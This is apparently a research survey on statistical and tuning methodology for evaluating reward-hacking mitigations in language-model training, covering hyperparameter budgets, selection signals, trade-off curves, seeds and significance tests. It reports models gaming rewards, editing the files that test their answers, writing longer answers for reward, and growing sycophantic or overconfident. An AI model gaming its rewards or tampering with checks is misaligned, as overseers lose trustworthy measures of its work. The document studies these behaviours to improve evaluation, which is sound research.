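The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix, a newer optimizer that adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. Its settings phased in this average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The average therefore had almost no effect, and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. A version that used the slow average came twelfth. If the team had published only the second-place entry's name and score, readers would have credited the new mechanism for the success of a tuned baseline.

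Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimizers. The scores below are the time limit divided by the time to reach the target, averaged over the nine tasks, so higher is better. If a run ended before reaching the target, they extrapolated. They counted a combination as a failure if its average score was 0.20 or less.

| Optimizer | Hyperparameters searched | Combinations that failed | Best score with one combination for all tasks | Best score when tuned for each task |
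|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | **0.99** | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | **1.97** |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

In the same set of runs, the best optimizer depends on how much tuning researchers are allowed to do. Muon is clearly the fastest if they tune it for each task, but NAdamW is slightly ahead if they must use the same settings for every task. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo has the highest expected score because almost none of its combinations of settings fail.

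### Trials, compute and extra hyperparameters

Two methods can use different amounts of compute for the same number of trials. If a mitigation needs several reward models, each of its runs may use twice as much compute as a baseline run. The baseline could then have 40 runs for the same compute as 20 mitigation runs, which would raise its expected best score by 0.29 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. Lourie and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of trials by the average compute per trial. Teja S and colleagues counted trials because their formula requires it, and found that their conclusions also held when they measured time instead.

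Whether to measure the tuning budget in compute or trials depends on the question. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time needs a curve plotted against compute, while a researcher who wants to know how well a method works once it has been tuned can plot against trials. If the methods rank differently in the two plots, readers should see both.

A mitigation also tends to have more hyperparameters than its baseline, because it usually adds a strength setting. Suppose a team tries three learning rates and three KL coefficients for the baseline, and the same values plus three strengths for the mitigation. The baseline then gets nine trials and the mitigation gets 27. If the strength had no effect and the extra runs differed only by chance, the mitigation's best run would still beat the baseline's by about half a standard deviation on average. The team could fix this by giving the baseline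 18 more trials, for example with a finer grid of learning rates.

When two methods get the same number of trials, the one with an extra hyperparameter is at a disadvantage because its trials have to cover a larger space. On classification tasks, Teja S and colleagues found that versions of Adam and gradient descent with fewer hyperparameters to tune did better on average for budgets of up to 16 trials. With larger budgets, tuning more hyperparameters sometimes improved results.

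*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) points out that a method can never do worse than a special case of itself if researchers tune both fully. For example, gradient descent with momentum becomes plain gradient descent when the momentum is zero. Many mitigations also become the baseline when their strength is zero. If such a mitigation does worse than its baseline on the measure used for tuning, the search was too small or its range left out zero. A tiny gain after an extensive search is weak evidence for the mitigation, because the worst it could do is tie with the baseline.

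### Who sets the search range

Two searches with the same number of trials can be unequal if one covers a better range. Dahl and colleagues tested this on AdamW alone, using a narrow search range and a broad one that contained it. With 20 trials, the narrow range gave better median results on all eight tasks. For one image classifier, the error was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one. Both ranges look reasonable, so a researcher could weaken a baseline by 1.6 points by searching too widely for the number of trials.

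A search range can also be too narrow. Choi and colleagues revisited a well-known 2017 study in which models trained with Adam classified images less accurately than those trained with simpler optimizers. That study had tuned the learning rate but left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. One of these, $\epsilon$, is a small constant originally meant to prevent division by zero and usually set to $10^{-8}$. When Choi and colleagues also tuned $\epsilon$ and the momentum, all the optimizers they compared reached nearly the same error. In four other experiments, the best values of $\epsilon$ spanned ten orders of magnitude. They suggest that the search range may be the most important reason why published rankings of optimizers disagree.

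Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated the image experiment with two hyperparameter grids. The simpler methods appeared to beat Adam with one grid but not with the other. Confidence intervals didn't prevent the contradiction, because they measure variation between runs, not the effect of choosing another grid.

Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that can pick any search settings and seeds within a limited computing time. A conclusion is unsafe if the demon could have produced evidence for its opposite. They prove that a modified random search can avoid such contradictory conclusions within the time limit. The proof guarantees only consistency, so the conclusion could still be wrong.

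The same thing could easily happen in a study of reward hacking. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, searching only the higher learning rates could make a mitigation look necessary when a baseline with a lower rate might do just as well.

Identical ranges don't solve the problem, just as identical learning rates don't. Choi and colleagues used preliminary runs to choose a separate range for each optimizer and task, and checked that the best values weren't at the edges. This gives each method a good chance, but they acknowledge that they can't easily measure the effort that went into choosing the ranges. Teja S and colleagues object that a user with a new task wouldn't know which ranges to choose. The difference in ranges probably explains much of the two groups' disagreement about Adam. Tuning all the hyperparameters worked well with ranges fitted to each task, while tuning only the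 learning rate was safer with general-purpose ranges.

In AlgoPerf, each team chooses the hyperparameter search range for its own algorithm, so the people setting each range want that method to do well. Researchers proposing a new mitigation usually have nobody in that role for the baseline, but they can partly make up for this by using a range from the baseline's own developers.

Readers can judge the result only if the paper reports each method's hyperparameter ranges, how the researchers sampled from them, the number of trials (including preliminary and abandoned ones), and the compute used per trial. Publishing the score of every trial lets others draw the tuning curves. In 2019, Card and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a leading language-processing conference against their own reporting checklist, and none included everything on it.

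### Methods without tested defaults

An equal tuning budget can seem unfair to a new method. Researchers have used Adam for years and know roughly which settings work, so they can start their search near good values. With a new mitigation, they may not even know the right order of magnitude for its strength, and could use half their trials finding it. A mitigation that works well might therefore lose to an older method only because researchers know less about how to tune it.

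AdEMAMix shows that this concern is reasonable. The version that came twelfth in AlgoPerf reached the language-modeling target in 27% of the allowed time, compared with 38% for the baseline. It ranked low because the same settings worked poorly on other tasks. A developer who only trains language models could have been wrong to dismiss it for its low rank.

Teja S and colleagues reply that ease of tuning is part of a method's value. They describe one optimizer that gives the best result in a very narrow range of settings and another that is nearly as good across a wide range. Most users would do better with the second, because they would probably never find the narrow range. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a method is flawed if it needs tuning but comes without a good search range, and that a benchmark should reflect this flaw.

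This reply is convincing when the question is which method a developer should use now, especially when the true reward is hidden and developers can't tell which settings are good. It is less convincing when the question is whether an idea works at all. A mitigation that loses after five tuning trials but wins after 50 may just need better defaults, and reporting a tuning curve instead of a single score would show this.

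Unfamiliarity is only part of the problem, because a mitigation's official budget also leaves out the tuning it received during development. Dahl and colleagues consider this hidden tuning nearly impossible to measure, and suggest testing the finished method on new tasks. In the first version of AlgoPerf, the organizers randomly picked altered versions of the tasks after all the entries were final. Researchers could similarly fix a mitigation's settings and then test it in an environment with an exploit they hadn't used during development.

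## Choosing settings when the true reward is hidden

Researchers need a score to choose among settings. In most of machine learning, they keep the setting that does best on held-out validation data. With reward hacking, the score they can see is the one the model learns to exploit, so the setting with the highest score may be the one that produces the most hacking.

### Three selection signals

Researchers can choose settings using the proxy reward, a small trusted sample of the true reward, or the full true reward that they use for the final test.

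Choosing settings by proxy reward requires the fewest assumptions, because every developer can measure it. But it favors settings that hack, and it can't be used to set the strength of a mitigation. If a mitigation works by reducing rewarded hacks, each increase in strength lowers the proxy reward, so the search will choose the weakest value. A partial remedy is to choose the smallest learning rate that reaches a nearly maximal verifier reward, as Li and colleagues did. Holding the proxy reward at a fixed level is not enough. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a constrained method that kept the proxy reward near a threshold, but the gold reward kept changing.

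A trusted sample might be a few hundred answers that people check carefully. It is often the most realistic signal because many developers could afford one. But small samples are noisy. Suppose 20 settings all give 60% correct answers, and researchers check 100 fresh answers from each. The standard error is 4.9 points, so the highest-scoring setting will appear to get about 69% correct. The final test therefore needs answers that weren't used for selection. A small sample can also miss rare hacks. If a model hacks in 1% of its answers, a sample of 100 contains no hack 37% of the time.

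Choosing settings by the full true reward, often called oracle selection, shows how well a method can perform with ideal settings. Developers usually can't measure the true reward, and if they could measure it for every answer, they could train on it directly. Oracle selection also favors methods that work very well in a narrow range of settings and fail badly elsewhere, because the search can avoid the settings where they fail.

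Some mitigations use information about the true reward during training. According to *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a penalty on hacking needs a detector throughout training, while removing hacks from the initial training examples needs a full correctness check, but only once. A fair comparison would let the baseline use the same detector or check, for example to choose a checkpoint.

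Researchers also use the true reward when they build a test environment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shortened its training runs to save time, then checked that training on the proxy still led to hacking and that training on the true reward still gave the best or nearly the best return. This is a sensible way to check that the environment exhibits the problem, but it isn't a search for the settings at which the baseline hacks least.

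### The precedent in domain generalization

Image recognition researchers faced a similar problem in domain generalization, where a classifier learns from several kinds of pictures, called domains, and must then work on a kind it has never seen. A classifier trained on photographs might have to recognize objects in cartoons. Developers have no validation data from the new domain.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing settings is part of the learning problem, so a method without a selection rule is "incomplete." Some earlier papers did not explain how they chose their settings and may have used the test data to do so.

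They compared plain training, which simply minimizes the average error, with eight specialized methods on seven datasets. Each method got 20 random combinations of settings per test domain, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They applied three selection rules to the same trials:

| Data used for selection | What the rule assumes | Plain training | Best specialized method |
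|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training domains | The new domain resembles the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | All domains come from a common source | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Pictures from the test domain (oracle) | Developers can measure what they want | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No specialized method's average accuracy across the datasets beat plain training's by more than one point under any rule. Plain training also beat the best published results on four datasets, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network and stronger data augmentation than most earlier work. The older methods might also improve with these changes.

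The selection rule changed which method scored higher on Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits in which the relationship between color and label changes across domains. When settings were selected with validation data from the training domains, a specialized method called invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 51.8% and plain training scored 52.0%. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training scored 58.5%. A paper that compared IRM under oracle selection with plain training under training-domain selection would report a gain of 18.2 points, of which 6.5 would come from the difference in selection rules.

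*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that ordinary selection fails because the validation images contain the same misleading correlations as the training images. Selecting settings by the proxy reward used in training has the same problem, since the proxy's flaws affect both training and selection.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, but they accept it for studying an idea that still lacks a selection rule. They ask researchers to label such results and limit access to the test domain. In their own experiments, each method could query the test domain 20 times, once at the final checkpoint for each combination of settings. A study of reward hacking could limit its true-reward measurements in the same way. It could also adapt the middle rule by choosing settings in environments with known exploits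 and testing them in a new one.

### How two methods can swap rank

The invented results below show how the signal used to choose settings can reverse a comparison between methods. The proxy reward is the share of answers that pass a grader, and the true reward is the share that are correct.

| Method | Learning rate | Pass the grader | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Low | 60% | 55% |
| Baseline | Medium | 70% | 62% |
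| Baseline | High | 90% | 35% |
| Mitigation | Low | 55% | 52% |
| Mitigation | Medium | 65% | 58% |
| Mitigation | High | 72% | 57% |

If researchers choose the rate by true reward, both methods get the medium rate and the baseline does better, 62% to 58%. If they choose it by proxy reward, both get the high rate and the mitigation does better, 57% to 35%. Like a method that needs no stopping rule, the mitigation helps only developers who can't see the true reward. Researchers should say so when they report the gain.

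The mitigation's advantage in this example depends on the developer having no trusted measurements, and even a small trusted sample would change the result. With 100 checked answers per setting, the developer would almost certainly notice that the baseline is much worse at the high rate than at the medium one. The developer couldn't reliably tell the mitigation's 58% from its 57%, but a one-point difference hardly matters.

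*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar reversal exactly, in a model with only a few possible outputs. The true reward starts at 0.31. It peaks at 0.680 under best-of-$n$ sampling, 0.666 under direct optimization of the output distribution, and 0.603 under a restricted method that can only condition on one feature. When all three methods push the proxy reward as far as the calculation allows, the order reverses, with the restricted method still at 0.603, direct optimization at 0.398, and best-of-$n$ sampling approaching 0.100. With a different flawed proxy, though, the restricted method's true reward fell to 0.042 while its proxy reward was 0.870.

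### One judge for training and testing

In experiments with a gold reward model, the same model labels the training data and scores the results. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, uses a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label data for proxies with 70 million and 160 million, and argues that the size difference justifies using it in place of human labelers. Using one model for both tasks is harmless within a synthetic experiment, because the gold model's score is the true reward by definition.

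Using the same language model to label the training data and judge the results does matter when readers take its verdict as a measure of real quality. Suppose the judge prefers long answers. The reward model learns this preference from the judge's labels, training makes the answers longer, and the judge then rates the longer answers as better. A mitigation that removed the bias would score lower than a method that reproduced it. Wang and colleagues warn that models trained on AI feedback inherit the supervising model's blind spots in this way.

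Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, review evidence that the problem can grow during training. In one experiment, a weak language model graded answers against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. Scoring the finished model with only the weak judge would have hidden this disagreement.

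A better test uses a judge from another model family that was not used in training or selection, and has people check some of its verdicts. Two language models may still share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

### Judging hacking and performance together

Because a model that has learned little also hacks little, researchers can't choose settings by the hack rate alone. Khalifa and colleagues found an example in an arithmetic game where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and can also edit the file that tests the answer. Every mitigation they tried on a 7-billion-parameter model brought hacking below 20%, but a strict instruction not to tamper with the tests also reduced the share of correct solutions to zero, and a milder instruction left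 it near 40%. Removing the hacks from the initial training examples kept hacking near zero, with about 78% of solutions correct.

On other coding tasks, the team counted hacks only among solutions that passed the visible tests, so that a model that failed everything would not look safe. This helps, but a model could still get a low hacking rate by solving only a few easy problems.

A trade-off curve shows hacking and correct answers together. Let $C(M,s)$ be the share of correct answers from method $M$ with settings $s$, and $H(M,s)$ its hack rate. The curve is

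$$T_M(h) = \max_s \{\, C(M,s) : H(M,s) \le h \,\}$$

which is the best performance available if at most a fraction $h$ of answers may be hacks. If one method's curve is higher at every $h$, that method is better whatever limit a developer sets. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the limit.

Many papers instead combine the two quantities into one score, $C - wH$, where the weight $w$ is the cost of a hack relative to the value of a correct answer. Suppose three settings give these results:

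| Setting | Correct | Hacks | Score with $w = 0.5$ | Score with $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | **60.0** | 50.0 |
| B | 64% | 12% | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| C | 60% | 5% | 57.5 | **55.0** |

Setting A wins if $w$ is below two-thirds, and C wins if $w$ is above. The result therefore depends on the weight, and a reader who sees only the final score can't recompute it for a different weight. Setting B doesn't win at any weight, yet it is the best choice for a developer who can accept hacking in up to 15% of answers.

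Selecting under such a cap makes the choice explicit, but it requires a trusted measurement of hacking and a margin for error. If a setting's true hack rate is 12%, about a third of 100-answer samples will show a rate of 10% or less. A search over many settings will tend to find one that meets the cap by luck, so researchers should measure the chosen setting again on new answers.

Varying the strength of a mitigation often traces out part of a trade-off curve. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits and another to detect them. As the pressure on the exploit-finding model rose from 0.1 to 0.5, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell from 43.0 to 36.4 and helpfulness rose from 76.5 to 78.6. Raising the pressure to 1.0 reduced sycophancy further, to 34.9, but helpfulness fell to 73.9. The default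 of 0.5 is a reasonable compromise, and the full results let developers with different priorities choose another value.

### ODIN's comparison of win score and length

*ODIN* (2024) built its whole comparison around a trade-off curve. The paper studies models that earn reward by writing longer answers, and uses average answer length as a measure of hacking. Its proposed mitigation, also called ODIN, is a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training makes their sum predict human preferences and also minimizes

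$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch, $L$ is the answer's length, and $r_Q$ and $r_L$ are the quality and length outputs. This pushes the information about length into $r_L$, which developers then discard, so the language model trains on $r_Q$ alone. The correlation between $r_Q$ and length was −0.03, and its accuracy on held-out preferences was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

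To compare the two reward models, the team trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, under many settings. Their grid for PPO covered three learning rates, four KL coefficients, three limits on the size of policy updates, three amounts of data per round and three limits on the reward, or 324 combinations, although they didn't finish all the runs with the weakest KL penalty. They evaluated each run at step 500, at the final step 702 and at the checkpoint with the highest reward on evaluation data. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's, and the team calculated

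$$\text{win score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{n}$$

so 50 means a tie. They plotted every checkpoint's win score against its average length. The upper edge of the points is the Pareto front, made up of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

Tuning alone helped the ordinary reward model. Stricter limits on policy updates raised its front by around 2.5 points without a limit on the reward, but the pattern was more complicated with one. A stronger KL penalty kept answers short but also brought the win score closer to the starting model's. A length penalty also raised the front, though less than ODIN did.

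ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's at every average length of 210 tokens or more, with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm. (The starting model averaged 220 tokens.) The baselines' fronts also included runs with reward limits and length penalties, so they came from a larger search than ODIN's, and a bigger tuning budget can't explain ODIN's lead.

Eight college students also compared models whose answers were similar in length, using 60 prompts at each of three answer lengths. They preferred the ODIN models at all three, by a wider margin for longer answers. This makes it less likely that GPT-4's bias toward longer answers produced the result.

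The protocol selects settings for every method using the final test measure, because the front keeps the highest GPT-4 scores and those scores are also the reported result. It therefore shows what each reward model can achieve with well-chosen settings, not what a developer would get without such a search. Individual points are also noisy. If GPT-4 declares a tie on 30% of prompts, a win score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, although using the same prompts for every model probably makes the differences between models more precise. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that the study used only one starting model and that its only direct comparison was against models trained with a length penalty.

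### What later studies kept

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adopted most of this protocol. It uses the same win score, plots each run as a separate point across a range of training settings, and compares Pareto fronts. Other studies kept only the accounting for length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives a win rate, a length-controlled win rate and an average length for each method. *reWordBench* (2025) recalculated its win rates using only pairs of answers within 3 tokens of each other in length. Its improved reward model still won 58%, 57% and 52% of these comparisons in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% is indistinguishable from a tie.

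Some later tests of ODIN returned to a fixed stopping time. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that ODIN did not prevent the win rate from falling during training, and compared the final models from all methods after one pass through the data. Lamparth and colleagues describe another team's test at a fixed training step, in which the ODIN model won 28% of comparisons with the unmitigated model and lost 31%. The ODIN model's answers were 21% shorter, averaging 206 tokens against 261, so this near tie might count as an improvement on a plot of win score against length.

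Writing longer answers is also only one way to exploit a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a length penalty, using four seeds at each penalty strength. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170 and left accuracy on a multiple-choice test unchanged. But the model expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. A curve of multiple-choice accuracy against length would have shown no harm from the penalty.

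They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none measured enough side effects to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained model's own answers, alongside correctness.

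## Seeds, intervals and significance tests

Two runs of the same method with the same settings can produce very different results. Before researchers credit a mitigation with a difference in hacking, they need to know how large a difference chance alone could cause.

### What an error bar covers

An error bar shows how much a result would vary if researchers repeated part of the experiment. The part being repeated depends on how they calculated the error bar.

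| Source of variation | What researchers have to repeat to measure it |
|---|---|
| Training seed | The training run |
| Reward model seed | The reward model's training, then the training run |
| Settings found by tuning | The search for settings |
| Evaluation prompts | The test, with other prompts |
| Sampled answers | The test, with the same prompts |
| Judge | The judging, with another judge model or other instructions |

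A training seed determines several random choices. In the reinforcement learning runs of *Contextual Candour* (2026), it could change the order of the data, the starting values of the trained weights and the answers the model sampled during training. The language model that judged those answers could also have introduced variation, even at a sampling temperature of zero.

The reward model's seed matters too. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar data. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different favorites more than half the time. Each language model learned the preferences of the particular reward model it was trained against. An experiment with one reward model and ten training seeds therefore leaves out a large source of variation.

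The word "seed" can refer to either training or sampling. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) states that its main intervals "capture scenario variance but not seed variance," and adds a check with five seeds. Those seeds only affect how the finished models sample their answers, so the check doesn't cover differences between training runs. Under the conference checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which factors their error bars capture.

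The effect of the training seed also depends on the measurement. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. The variation between runs was larger than the effect of any tested change to the data or training recipe, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended.

### One algorithm against itself

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how misleading a few seeds can be. They trained TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on a simulated running robot, with the same settings and different seeds. Then they split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like the curves of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave $p = 0.0016$. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods are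 really the same.)

This demonstration shows that such a split can happen, but not how often. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and Henderson and colleagues show one of them. *GEP-PG* (2018) measured the frequency for another algorithm by training it 40 times and repeatedly comparing random groups of 20 runs. On a simple driving task, significance tests found a false difference in 0% to 5.1% of comparisons, about what a 5% threshold should allow. Those tests had 20 runs per group, but all the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

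Researchers can run the same check on their own data by applying their planned analysis to two random groups of baseline runs. If the analysis often finds a difference between the groups, it is faulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples of answers from one model.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured several sources of variation separately on five supervised learning tasks. Resampling the training and test data had the largest effect. Changing the network's initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as changing the initial weights. The order could differ in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data.

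Runs that share a fixed choice, such as settings from a single search, have correlated errors. If each of $k$ runs has variance $v$ and the average correlation between runs is $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho v$$

More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches $\rho v$. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was at best as precise as averaging two fully independent repetitions, each with its own search. Varying everything except the search worked much better and took 51 times less compute than repeating the search every time. A study of reward hacking could similarly give each run a new data order and, where possible, a new reward model, which would take little or no extra compute if the reward models already exist.

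### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then randomly sampled smaller sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The median scores varied so much that published rankings were unreliable. For example, the algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although the published scores had put OTR ahead.

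They recommend reporting intervals from a stratified bootstrap. The software draws runs at random with replacement, separately for each game, and recalculates the overall score. It repeats this many times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With ten runs per game these intervals were reliable, but with three they were too narrow.

For the overall score, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. When they re-examined results on Procgen, a set of 16 games, several algorithms reported as improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game.

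These tools suit scores that vary smoothly and benchmarks with many tasks. A study of reward hacking often has one or two environments and a few runs in each, and its results may not vary smoothly.

### Runs that either find the exploit or don't

Three seeds can be enough when runs differ little. *PolicyLong* (2026) trained its method and a rival with the same three seeds and found an average gain of 1.67 points, with a 95% interval from 1.19 to 2.14. The interval was narrow because each method's scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.16.

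Hacking is often different, because the model finds the exploit in some runs and never does in others. Of ten unmitigated coding runs in *hacktrace* (2026), seven ended in hacking, two collapsed and one stayed honest.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split among models that differed only in seed, with one cluster generalizing well to longer inputs and the other doing poorly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps in performance to the moment when a model learns the attention pattern that a task needs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that language models that differed only in seed also varied substantially in how much they relied on stereotyped correlations, a kind of shortcut.

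A mean and standard deviation describe such results badly. Suppose five of ten runs hack in 95% of their answers and the other five in 1%. The mean is 48% and the standard deviation is 50 points, but no run is near 48%, and one standard deviation below the mean is less than zero. The interquartile mean can be worse. If only two of ten runs hack, both are dropped with the top quarter, and the result is close to zero. Dropping them may be reasonable for game scores, but a developer who wants to prevent hacking can't ignore the worst fifth of the runs.

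It is better to show every run and count those in which the model hacked, using a threshold chosen in advance, such as hacks in more than half of the final answers. Collapsed runs need a separate count.

### The arithmetic of a few runs

Fisher's exact test compares two such counts. Suppose all three baseline runs hack and none of the three mitigated runs do. If the method made no difference, the three hacked runs could be any three of the six, and there are 20 ways to choose them. Only one puts all three in the baseline group, and one puts all three in the other group. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. The same calculation for other results gives:

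| Baseline runs that hacked | Mitigated runs that hacked | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.029 |
| 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.087 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.033 |

With three runs per method, even perfect separation between the methods can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With ten, significance depends on whether four or five baseline runs happened to find the exploit.

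*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that Fisher's test is conservative. The test takes the total number of hacked runs as given. Without that assumption, if both methods hack with the same probability $q$, the chance of a perfect separation in either direction is $2q^3(1-q)^3$, which is at most about 3.1%. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by treating all hacking rates as equally likely. After three hacked runs against none, it gives a 98.6% probability that the baseline hacks more often. So this result is fairly good evidence for some difference, and I wouldn't dismiss it because Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.10. But researchers should choose the test before they see the results.

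Three runs say much less about the size of the difference. If a mitigated run hacks with probability $q$, the chance of no hacked runs in $n$ is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows, at one-sided 95% confidence:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of three runs shows hacking, the true rate could still be as high as 63%, and if none of ten does, it could be as high as 26%. Likewise, if all three baseline runs show hacking, the true baseline rate could be as low as 37%. The data are therefore compatible with either a very large reduction or a small one.

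A small experiment can also miss a mitigation that works perfectly. Suppose that half of all baseline runs hack and no mitigated run ever does:

| Runs per method | Hacked baseline runs needed for $p < 0.05$ | Chance of getting that many |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Impossible | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 5 | 62% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% |

A comparison needs fewer runs in an environment where the baseline nearly always hacks, which is a legitimate reason to choose that environment. Needing fewer runs doesn't justify choosing baseline settings that make hacking worse.

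### Why more prompts can't replace more runs

All the answers from one model depend on the same training run, so thousands of test prompts do not give thousands of separate observations. If that run found the exploit by luck, the answers to every prompt will reflect that luck. Testing on more prompts takes much less compute than training the model again, but it does not remove this dependence.

Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the hack rate between training runs, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between answers within a run. With $n$ runs and $m$ independent test answers per run, the variance of the average hack rate is

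$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

More prompts reduce only the second term. Suppose again that runs hack in either 95% or 1% of their answers, with equal probability, and that researchers train three models and test each on 1,000 prompts. The true standard error is 27 points. A formula that treats the 3,000 answers as independent gives about 0.9 points, which is 30 times too small. Testing on a million prompts would still leave the standard error at 27 points.

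This mistake is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that records a million data packets in one run, which amounts to "one experimental unit, observed a million times." It advises researchers to reduce each independent run to one number and calculate statistics from those numbers. Li and colleagues do this in their multiplication task by resampling whole seeds to get their intervals.

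The planned analysis in *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) counted 90 pairs of results, although some were two readings of the same trained model. This overstated the effective sample size roughly tenfold, and the difference was significant only with the incorrect count.

### Error bars for finished models

Statistics based on prompts can still be used for the narrower task of comparing two finished models, which may be all a developer needs when choosing which one to release. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For $n$ independent questions with scores $s_i$, the standard error of the mean $\bar s$ is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}$.

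Questions often come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. To account for this, let $d_c$ be the sum, over all the questions in group $c$, of each score's difference from the mean. The clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}$$

If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, their deviations from the average add up instead of canceling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Reusing the same prompts has a similar effect. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts from Gemini models and estimates that they carry as much information as 1,716 independent responses. Its published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow, though its main conclusions still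 hold in a clustered analysis.

In principle, Miller's formula also works with training runs as the groups, but it needs many groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow in small samples.

Miller also recommends testing both models on the same questions and analyzing the difference in their scores on each one. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtracting the scores removes that shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers to a given question. The noise in the answers was usually larger, so averaging several sampled answers per question reduces the total noise a great deal. On a programming test with 164 problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison, but by only 2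 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

These gains in precision can be misleading in a study of training methods. Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with pairing alone and 3.5 when the scores were also averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. The larger difference is strong evidence that one run produced a better model, but it can't show that one method is better, because another seed could have reversed the order.

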